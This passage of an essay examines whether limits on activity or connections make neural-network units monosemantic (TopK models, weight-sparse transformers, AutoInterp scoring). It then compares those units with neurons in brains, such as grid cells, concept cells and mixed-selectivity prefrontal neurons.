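The table shows the AutoInterp scores of 100 random units from each network. The dense network with 1,024 units predicts text about as well as the TopK model.

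| Network | Hidden units per layer | Active units per token | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| TopK | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The scoring language model got about 17 of 20 passages right for an average TopK unit, compared with 12 for a unit in the dense network with equal loss.

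The third row helps separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. Making the dense layer eight times wider raised the score by 0.06, and the two intervals overlap. Adding TopK at the same width raised it by another 0.20, and those intervals do not overlap. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came with the limit on activity. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the improvement to sparsity, not width.

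That is fair for dense networks, but it doesn't show that sparsity would work in a narrow network. They report no score for a narrow one with TopK. With 256 units and a K of 8, an average unit would fire on about 3% of tokens, 32 times as often as in the main model. To fire that often, it would have to respond to a much more common feature or to many more features. I suspect narrow TopK units are considerably more mixed, though anyone could check this with the 35 released networks.

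The result also seems to conflict with the conclusion in *Towards Monosemanticity* that training for sparse activity could not make language models monosemantic. But here eight units are active at once, rather than one, and children's stories may contain few enough features for 8,192 units per layer to cover most of them.

### What the score can miss

The score depends on how the test samples its passages. Each unit is active in ten of its 20 passages, and strong activations are more likely to enter the sample than weak ones. If the model rejects every silent passage correctly, the score is

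score = ½ + ½ × (share of the active passages that fit the description)

At a score of 0.866, about 73% of the active passages fit the description. The scoring model may have misjudged some of the rest, and others may have a second meaning that the description left out.

Suppose a unit responds to loud noises and responds just as often, but a tenth as strongly, to something unrelated. The weak responses make up only about 9% of the sampled passages. A description that mentions only loud noises therefore scores about 0.95, although half of the unit's responses have nothing to do with noise. A unit with two equally strong meanings scores 0.75 if the description covers one of them and 1 if it covers both. So a high score shows that a short description predicts the unit's stronger responses, but the unit may still have more than one meaning.

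Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random units by hand, including their weaker responses, and judged that each responded to a specific concept. One unit responds to planning verbs, another to loud sounds and another to the moral at the end of a story. At a tenth of its peak response, the moral unit still fires on related phrases such as "learned that". Another unit responds most strongly to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at a tenth of its peak it fires on less clearly related words, such as "that" in "heard that" and "It" in "It was foolish". Weak responses of this kind barely affect the score.

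The experiment also can't show how much the results vary between training runs, because all 35 networks started from the same random seed. The intervals in the table account only for variation from the choice of 100 units. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small learns mostly surface patterns of grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions. It cannot learn abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, and features of that kind might be harder to represent with dedicated units.

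### Trading width for sparsity

The 35 networks show how much width a limit on activity requires. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss on new text with the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width as a multiple of 256. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while cutting K from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3%. To keep the loss constant while K falls by a factor of 8, the width has to grow by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. The uncertainty in the two exponents allows anything from about 1.9 to 3.

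This penalty is modest, but it applies to networks that already have a limit. The TopK model compares less favourably with a dense network, as it needs 8,192 units to match a dense one with 1,024. Just finding the eight largest activations takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer and token, four times as many as the dense layer needs in total. A brain that gained sparsity in the same way would use resting energy for eight times as many neurons.

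Very wide layers also waste units. In the main model, 3.5% of the units were dead (they fired on fewer than one token in a million), even though the researchers kept restarting inactive ones. With twice the width and the same K, 22.9% were dead. So the formula probably can't be extended to much wider and sparser networks without better ways of keeping units in use.

### Compressing the sparse layer

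Korznikov and colleagues then did the reverse and trained a dense layer of 1,024 units, with no limit on activity, to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192. The dense layer's error was about 8% of the variance of the sparse layer's output.

They measured the dense layer's average activity whenever a particular sparse unit was active. About 20 dense units accounted for 80% of that activity, and about 150 sparse units accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one dense unit. These figures are consistent, because 8,192 sparse units with 20 links each, shared among 1,024 dense units, give 160 links per dense unit. One dense unit combined sparse units for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

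The figure of 150 somewhat overstates the mixing, because eight sparse units fire on a typical token, and a dense unit that responds to one of them will also appear linked to the other seven. The weights are firmer evidence of mixing. A dense unit's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the weighted average of its sparse units' weights, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the units.

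The experiment shows that polysemantic units can carry out nearly the same computation as much clearer ones, which supports the view that units become polysemantic when there are too few of them. But the dense layer had both fewer units and no limit on activity, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A dense copy with 8,192 units would have separated them.

Because the sparse units were known, they could also be used to test sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the sparse layer's output, with the right number of elements and the right K, found directions with an average similarity of only 0.465 to the true ones. A method that learned to predict the layer's output from its input reached 0.709.

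### TopK on ordinary web text

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried a similar rule on educational web pages, a harder test than children's stories. They applied TopK to the hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and kept 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 entries. Their models had up to 24 layers, with no limit on the last two. They phased in the limit over the first fifth of training.

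Individual entries became more selective. The researchers measured each entry's token entropy, which is low when the entry responds mainly to a few tokens and high when it responds to many. It was 6 to 7 in the TopK layers, compared with 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers of the ordinary models and 8 to 9 near their last layers. It rose sharply in the two layers without a limit. The ordinary models are a weak comparison, though, because their hidden states have no privileged basis that would make single entries likely to be meaningful.

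Takahashi and colleagues write that the limit "does not materially degrade language-model performance", but their results for the largest model show a larger loss of ability than that suggests.

| 24-layer model | Perplexity on new text | Accuracy on easy science questions | Accuracy on choosing a sentence's ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2,048 entries | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% |
| TopK, 64 of 2,048 entries | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% |
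| Ordinary, 1,024 entries | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% |

A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next token is as hard for the model as choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On perplexity, the TopK model matches an ordinary one with half as many entries, which is close to the trade-off on children's stories. On the two tests, where guessing gives about 25%, the TopK model does much worse than the smaller ordinary model. A network with limited activity can therefore keep its average loss and still lose abilities that the average doesn't reflect. Korznikov and colleagues compared their networks mainly by loss, so they might have missed a similar effect.

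### Limiting connections instead of activity

A designer can also limit the number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, reducing the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activity, though more mildly, by keeping the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values at each point.

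A limit on active units and a limit on connections affect a polysemantic unit differently. If a unit responds to both French text and dates, it takes up one active place under TopK whichever occurs, so the second meaning doesn't take up another. But the unit needs incoming connections to detect each feature, and later units need connections to other units to tell the two apart, so the second meaning uses up some of the few connections available.

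To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. A circuit was a set of units and channels (the entries of the hidden state) and the connections between them. The circuits in weight-sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models of similar loss. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 elements and 9 connections. One element detected an opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Firing rates can't be negative, so a brain would need a baseline rate or a pair of ON and OFF neurons to do what the second element does.

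Gao and colleagues separated the two limits by varying one at a time.

- Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on ordinary text.
- Adding more parameters while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.
- Making the activations sparser helped at first, but beyond some point it gave a worse combination of loss and circuit size.

They also found that sparser weights made hidden-state activity more concentrated without any direct pressure on it, and allowed more activations without the features becoming polysemantic. So limits on connections and limits on activity overlap in their effects, and a mild limit on activity works best alongside a strict limit on connections.

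These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to compete with the most capable models. They also could not yet keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both problems. The units are not fully monosemantic either. Some elements had the same meaning across all the training text, but others did not, and in the harder tasks concepts were still spread over several elements that also had other functions.

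### How far to trust the small circuits

Finding a small circuit for a task doesn't prove that the whole network does the task that way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 elements for a nonsense task, in which the correct word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The circuit for the sensible version had about 10 elements.

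Elements also changed meaning when the rest of the network was switched off. One element responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model. The replication's author attributes this to the search method, not to weight-sparse training. The same doubt applies to a Sparse Transformer result, in which a median of 12 units was enough to reproduce a prediction when all others were set to zero.

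Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by testing single weights in otherwise intact models. They removed one weight, found the words where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for those words. A weight counted as interpretable if the rule reliably captured at least three quarters of its effect on new text.

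| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Many of these weights had effects too small to measure, so the lack of a rule doesn't show that they are polysemantic. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter had a reliable rule.

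### Energy limits and wiring limits

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defines activation sparsity as each feature being active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity as most features having no connection to most others. Activation sparsity resembles a brain's limit on energy for spikes, while circuit sparsity resembles its limit on wiring.

TopK matches the energy limit well but not exactly, because it limits the number of active units but not how strongly they respond. With the same energy, a brain could have 16 neurons firing at 25 Hz or 8 firing at 50 Hz. TopK with a limit of 8 units would rule out the first case, and it would allow the 8 neurons to fire at any rate.

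By Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron connects to about one in a million of the others, a share a thousand times smaller than in the weight-sparse models. But it is the small number of connections per unit, rather than the small share, that discourages a second meaning in those models. With 2,048 channels, 1 in 1,000 is about two connections, and Gao and colleagues had to guarantee each unit at least four. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses, enough to respond to several unrelated things, so a wiring limit like the cortex's may put little pressure on it to have only one meaning.

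## Whether neurons in brains respond to fewer things than units in networks

If the need to save energy makes neurons monosemantic, recordings from brains should show neurons that each respond to only one thing. The most specific prediction comes from the theory of Whittington and colleagues, in which an energy limit makes each neuron represent one variable only if the variables' extreme values can occur together in any combination. The best-studied test case is the entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus that helps animals keep track of where they are.

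### Cells for places and cells for objects

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many points on the floor, arranged like the corners in a sheet of equilateral triangles. An object-vector cell fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, such as 20 centimetres north, wherever the object is. Whittington and colleagues point out that in rodents, different cells produce these two responses.

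To test whether their constraints produce the same division, they trained a network to report, for every location in a room, its position, whether it held an object, and which way to move to reach an object. They kept their usual three constraints, with a ReLU for nonnegativity, and added a term that required each movement to change the network's activity by a fixed rule, so the network could work out its position from its own movements.

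When the objects stood in different places in different contexts, the units split into two groups. Some had grid-like patterns that stayed the same when the objects moved. Others fired around the objects and did not fire when the room had none. Without the ReLU, the units formed a single group, each with several irregular peaks. When the objects always stood in the same places, so that position predicted where they were, the grid-like patterns shifted towards them.

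The model matches the rodent data well, but neuroscientists had described both kinds of cell before the theory existed, so it explains a known fact. The comparison removed only the nonnegativity constraint, which ordinary ReLU networks also have, so it isn't evidence that the penalty on activity separated the two groups.

Dorrell and colleagues apply the same reasoning within the grid cells, which come in groups called modules, each with its own lattice. If no spacing is a simple multiple of another, the lattices combine freely as the animal moves, and the theory predicts separate cells for each lattice.

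Grid cells also show that whether a neuron has one meaning depends on how its responses are described. Someone who knows that the relevant variable is position would say that a grid cell represents one variable. Someone who saw only photographs of the places where it fires might find a doorway, a water bowl and a patch of bare floor, and would call the cell polysemantic.

### Two experiments with rewards

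Two 2019 studies appear to disagree about whether rewards disturb grid cells. In *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, Boccara, Nardin and colleagues trained rats on a cheeseboard maze, a platform with holes that can hide food. The rats had to learn three new reward locations every day. The researchers recorded from the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus before, during and after learning, with no food in the sessions before and after.

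After learning, 89% of the grid cells, 84% of other entorhinal cells that respond to position and 79% of place cells in the hippocampus had at least one firing location that had moved significantly closer to a reward. The effect was strongest for firing locations near a reward and hardly detectable beyond about 30 centimetres. A statistical model that included only the rats' routes, speeds and headings failed to reproduce the shifts, so changes in those variables after learning don't explain them. The shifts lasted overnight in the entorhinal cortex but faded in the hippocampus.

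*Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps* (Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo, 2019) compared entorhinal activity during free foraging with activity during a task in which rats had to remember where a reward was. According to Dorrell and colleagues, the grids rotated in this experiment but still represented only position, whereas in Boccara and colleagues' experiment they warped and came to represent position and reward together.

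Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether position and reward were independent. Dorrell and colleagues point out that this can't be right, because the two were correlated in both experiments. But Butler and colleagues' rats also foraged for randomly placed food, so every combination of position and reward could occur. On the cheeseboard, the rewards stayed in the same three places all day, so many combinations never occurred.

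They tested this explanation on a recurrent network that had to report its position and its displacement from a reward. In some simulated rooms the rewards were scattered at random, and in the others they were in one of two fixed locations. The network kept separate units for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case single units responded to both. In this simulation, whether units mixed the two depended much more on which combinations of position and displacement were possible than on how often each combination occurred.

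The theory explains the mixing only if the code adapts to the current day's rewards. The rewards on the cheeseboard moved every day, so over several weeks a rat would have met many more combinations than in a single day. Firing locations did move within a day, but they also kept part of the previous day's shift, so the cells' memory lasted longer than a day.

Three of the rats also explored a familiar open field with no learned goals. Experimenters usually scatter food in such a field to keep a rat moving. If they did so here, the rats had some experience of random rewards, and in the simulation some experience of random rewards was enough to keep the units separate.

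The two experiments may also conflict less than the theory assumes. *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* reports that the maps changed to include the learned location, and that this made the rat's position easier to decode near the reward. Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World* describes both groups as finding that reward training deformed the grids. Even a pure rotation breaks a strict rule of one variable per neuron, because a cell that fires at one spot while a rat forages and at another while it remembers a reward depends on the task as well as on position.

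Many other entorhinal neurons respond to mixtures of position, heading and speed. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that some of these only look mixed because experimenters left out a variable that the cell follows, but they accept clear evidence that cells responding to both position and velocity are truly mixed. Those cells help update the grid as the animal moves, which requires combining position and velocity.

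### Neurons that respond to one concept

The strongest evidence for neurons with one meaning comes from people with epilepsy. Doctors sometimes implant electrodes before surgery to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use them to record single neurons. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, in eight patients. They showed about 90 pictures in a session to find what made each neuron respond, then showed several different pictures of the people, places and objects that had triggered responses.

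Of 993 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters whose signals the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to very different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Some, such as the "Halle Berry" neuron, also responded to the written name. These cells are monosemantic at a high level of abstraction, since a photograph of an actress and the letters of her name share almost no visual features.

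But the 51 cells are only 5% of the recorded units, and they became famous because they were exceptional. The network tests in earlier sections scored randomly chosen units. A fair comparison would compare random neurons with random network units, or the best 5% of each.

Networks trained without a penalty on activity can also have similar units. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. People also encounter faces and names together, so this kind of pairing, rather than a need to save energy, may explain the responses in both brains and networks.

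Concept cells probably respond to more concepts than experimenters find by showing pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 concepts that a person knows, or 0.5%. If a session tests 90 concepts at random, there is a 36% chance that the neuron responds to at least one of them. In four out of five of those cases, it responds to exactly one and looks like a neuron for that concept alone. Quian Quiroga and his co-authors have argued that the cells are not dedicated to single concepts, and estimated in 2008 that each may respond to 50 to 150 things.

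Neurons that respond to faces offer more direct evidence about single factors. In 2021, Irina Higgins and colleagues analysed how 159 neurons in a face-selective area of macaque cortex responded to 2,100 pictures of faces. They compared each neuron with single units in several networks, including a β-VAE, which is explicitly trained to make its units independent and whose units came to represent properties such as gender or age. The neurons matched the β-VAE's units better than they matched the units of ordinary networks trained to classify images, or the measurements of a hand-built model of faces.

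The result closest to the argument's conclusion is that neurons in a brain resembled units in a network trained to be disentangled, with separate units for separate factors, more than they resembled units in an ordinary network. But all the pictures were of faces, so the experiment couldn't show whether a neuron for age also responds to something that isn't a face. The match was also a matter of degree, and it doesn't show why the neurons are like this. Representing factors separately could help a brain learn about new faces even if spikes used no energy.

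In an earlier study of the same area, published in 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao concluded that each neuron responds to a face's position along one direction in a 50-dimensional space. A neuron whose direction combines many of those dimensions looks mixed, but it may look much purer when described with the factors that a β-VAE finds.

### Neurons that combine variables

In prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and working memory, the evidence suggests the opposite. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from 237 neurons in monkeys doing a memory task. On each trial a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, and then had to either recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the objects in order. Four possible objects gave 12 sequences, and the two kinds of task brought the total to 24 conditions.

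Many neurons responded to combinations of object, position in the sequence and task in ways that a sum of separate effects could not explain. Rigotti and colleagues argued that such responses are useful because they let a simple readout perform many tasks.

A small example shows why. Suppose a and b are variables that are each 0 or 1, and a downstream neuron should fire when exactly one of them is 1. If one neuron carries a and another carries b, no weighted sum with a threshold can do this. Of the 16 ways to sort the four cases into two groups, such a readout manages 14, and this is one of the two it can't do. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both are 1 solves the problem:

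readout = a + b − 2 × (a and b)

The readout is 1 when exactly one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are about 17 million ways to sort 24 conditions into two groups, so a varied set of mixed neurons makes far more tasks possible.

Rigotti and colleagues also compared trials on which the monkeys recalled the sequence correctly with error trials. The population could separate fewer groupings on error trials, mainly because the nonlinear mixing was weaker. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mixing helps with the task.

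Whittington and colleagues accept that mixed selectivity exists and list other cases. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, incoming signals spread in nearly random mixtures to about ten times as many cells. Hippocampal cells in rodents respond to combinations of place and sensory cues, which may help form new memories quickly. But they doubt that mixing is the general rule in prefrontal and similar areas, and cite studies in which separate neurons represent separate factors or tasks.

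They offer a possible reason for the difference. After long training on a few kinds of trial, an animal can solve a task by recognising the kind of trial, without working out the separate variables. A neuron that responds to one kind of trial then seems to respond to a mixture of variables when an experimenter describes it by object and task. Separate variables would be more useful to an animal that has to handle new combinations, so studies of highly trained monkeys may find more mixing than studies of animals in varied surroundings.

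Limiting energy use can also favour mixed neurons on some tasks. Whittington and Dorrell describe networks that learn the two-variable task above with an extra input that separates the two answers by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, the network relies on the extra input and uses two units. When Δ is small, the extra input would need large weights, so the network uses four units instead. Each of these is mixed with respect to a and b, but responds to only one of their four combinations. Whittington and Dorrell show that the difference in energy use is enough to produce the switch from two units to four.

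So prefrontal neurons are evidence against the claim that brains give each neuron one variable, but much less clearly against the looser claim that each neuron has one meaning. The same is true of Johnston and colleagues' argument that mixed codes resist noise. Some prefrontal neurons also have surprisingly clear meanings. Whittington and Dorrell mention cells tuned to progress through a task and cells tuned to reversing a sequence.

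### Scoring brains and networks with one measure

Testing whether neurons are more monosemantic than units would require scoring both with the same method. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. For each neuron or unit, they took the five images that excited it most and used a separate image network, instead of human judges, to measure how similar those images looked. A study with human judges had cost $12,000. The automatic scores agreed with human judgments reasonably well in the early layers of ResNet50, an image network, but less well in later layers.

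The measure also applies to directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The researchers found directions in an early layer with 256 units using K-means, which groups images that produce similar patterns of activity. The top images for these directions looked more alike than those for single units, even units that already scored well. The advantage was largest when the researchers judged images by colour and smallest when they judged by category.

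They then applied the method to three datasets of responses from visual cortex, and their conclusions largely held. Klindt and colleagues summarised the result in 2025, writing that combinations of neurons outperformed individual neurons on average in both the brain data and the networks. This suggests that the brain might use superposition too, because combining visual neurons should rarely help if each one already stood for one thing.

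Part of the gain has a less interesting explanation. K-means groups images that evoke similar activity, so it searches for directions whose top images resemble one another, while a neuron's direction comes straight from the recording. The method also ignores weaker responses.

The comparison sets neurons against combinations of neurons within each system, so it doesn't show whether brains or networks have the purer elements. The scores have arbitrary units. They also depend on the set of images, because five pictures from a narrow collection look more alike than five from a broad one. Comparing brain and network scores would require using the same images for both.

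Another approach is to test whether single elements correspond across systems. Khosla and colleagues reported in 2024 that brains and image networks have preferred axes, meaning that individual units, or voxels (the smallest volumes a brain scan can resolve), respond in similar ways in different networks and different people. If the axes were arbitrary, single elements would match across systems no better than they would after one system's code was randomly rotated.

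This makes single neurons and units worth studying, but a preferred axis can have more than one meaning. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, note that networks might converge on the same superposition, so that each unit mixes the same features in every network. They also show how mixing lowers the match between systems. If features are independent and equally strong, and each unit weights its features equally, the correlation between two units depends only on how much their features overlap.

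| Features of a unit in system 1 | Features of a unit in system 2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | A and B | 0.71 |
| A | A, B and C | 0.58 |
| A and B | B and C | 0.5 |
| A and B | A and B | 1 |

We can't determine from similarity scores alone which system is more monosemantic. A low match could occur because one system is monosemantic and the other mixed, or because both are mixed in different ways, while a perfect match could occur because both are monosemantic or both are mixed in the same way.

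Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 units. The networks in each pair differed only in their starting weights. They learned many of the same features but arranged them differently across units, and nearly all the best matches between units had correlations below 0.5. After sparse autoencoders separated the features, the match between networks rose sharply with 16 and 32 units but fell with 8, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

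They also used image networks to predict brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. When they replaced a network's units with the elements of a sparse autoencoder, which separates the network's features, predictions for one person improved by 13.9% for a ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns. This improvement is what one would expect if brains have less superposition than networks.

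But one would also expect this improvement if brains mix features just as much. A weighted sum of 100 mixed units can't recover 1,000 features, while a weighted sum of separated features can reproduce any mixture of them. So the improvement shows that the separated features help predict the scans, but the brain could still mix them. Each voxel also averages the activity of many neurons, so it can respond to several features even if none of its neurons does. Longon and colleagues call it "uncertain that brains exhibit superposition at all", and mention that the autoencoder may have built new features instead of recovering the network's own.

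None of these studies finds that neurons in brains are more monosemantic than units in networks. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that the brain is easier to interpret than people often think, but they don't measure neurons and units on a common scale. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have given randomly chosen neurons and units the same inputs and scored how many meanings each has.

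### What would distort a direct comparison

The most basic of several problems for such a study is that the cortex has far more neurons than a network layer has units. Human cortex has about 16 billion neurons (Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2009), somewhat fewer than the 19 billion Lennie assumed, while one layer of the largest Gemma model discussed earlier has 21,504 hidden units. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that polysemanticity decreases as layers get wider in toy models. If brain neurons responded to fewer things than network units, the reason might therefore be that brains have more neurons for each feature they need to represent, rather than anything to do with energy. A comparison would need networks of several widths to separate the two explanations.

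The answer would also depend on which networks one chose. The same survey reports that researchers disagree about whether monosemanticity helps or hurts a model's performance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* tests whether units that appear in similar form in different networks become more selective than other units as networks grow. If selectivity changes with scale in different ways for different units, an average for "trained networks" means little. An average for brains has the same problem, because the entorhinal cortex and the prefrontal cortex appear so different.

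Neurons seem to respond to fewer things than units do partly because experimenters can test them on far fewer inputs. If a feature occurs in one input in 10,000, an experimenter needs about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including it. At one picture a second, as in Tang and colleagues' recordings from macaques, that takes more than eight hours. A language model can process 30,000 tokens in moments, so researchers can search millions of tokens for the rarer features a unit responds to.

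Noise also hides weak responses in neurons, whereas a unit's activation can be read exactly even at 5% of its maximum. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for its favourite picture, 2 for one unrelated picture and 1 for most others. Over six repetitions, the unrelated picture produces 12 spikes on average and an ordinary one produces 6. With Poisson noise, that difference is only about 1.4 standard deviations, too small to count as a response. Quian Quiroga and colleagues required a response to exceed the neuron's baseline activity by five standard deviations. This sensibly limited false positives across so many pictures, but it also excluded weak responses to unrelated things. Many polysemantic units would look monosemantic too under a comparable threshold on their activations.

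Electrodes are biased towards busy neurons, and it's hard to guess which way this distorts the comparison. The neurons they miss might be the most selective ones in the brain, or they might be cells that nobody has found the right stimulus for. Focusing on cells that respond to the experimenter's pictures has a clearer effect, because it leaves out neurons whose responses make no sense in the experimenter's terms.

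Experiments on brains usually use a much narrower range of inputs and descriptions than studies of networks. An experimenter who varies only a rat's position and the location of food can find that a neuron responds to at most two variables. A language model reads text about everything, and the person or program judging its units can describe them with any concept. Restricting the inputs to the same two variables would make many units look simpler, so a fair test would have to widen the inputs for the brain or narrow them for the network. Natural images are probably the best place to start, since Tang and colleagues have already recorded about a thousand neurons responding to thousands of them, and a network can process the same images unchanged.
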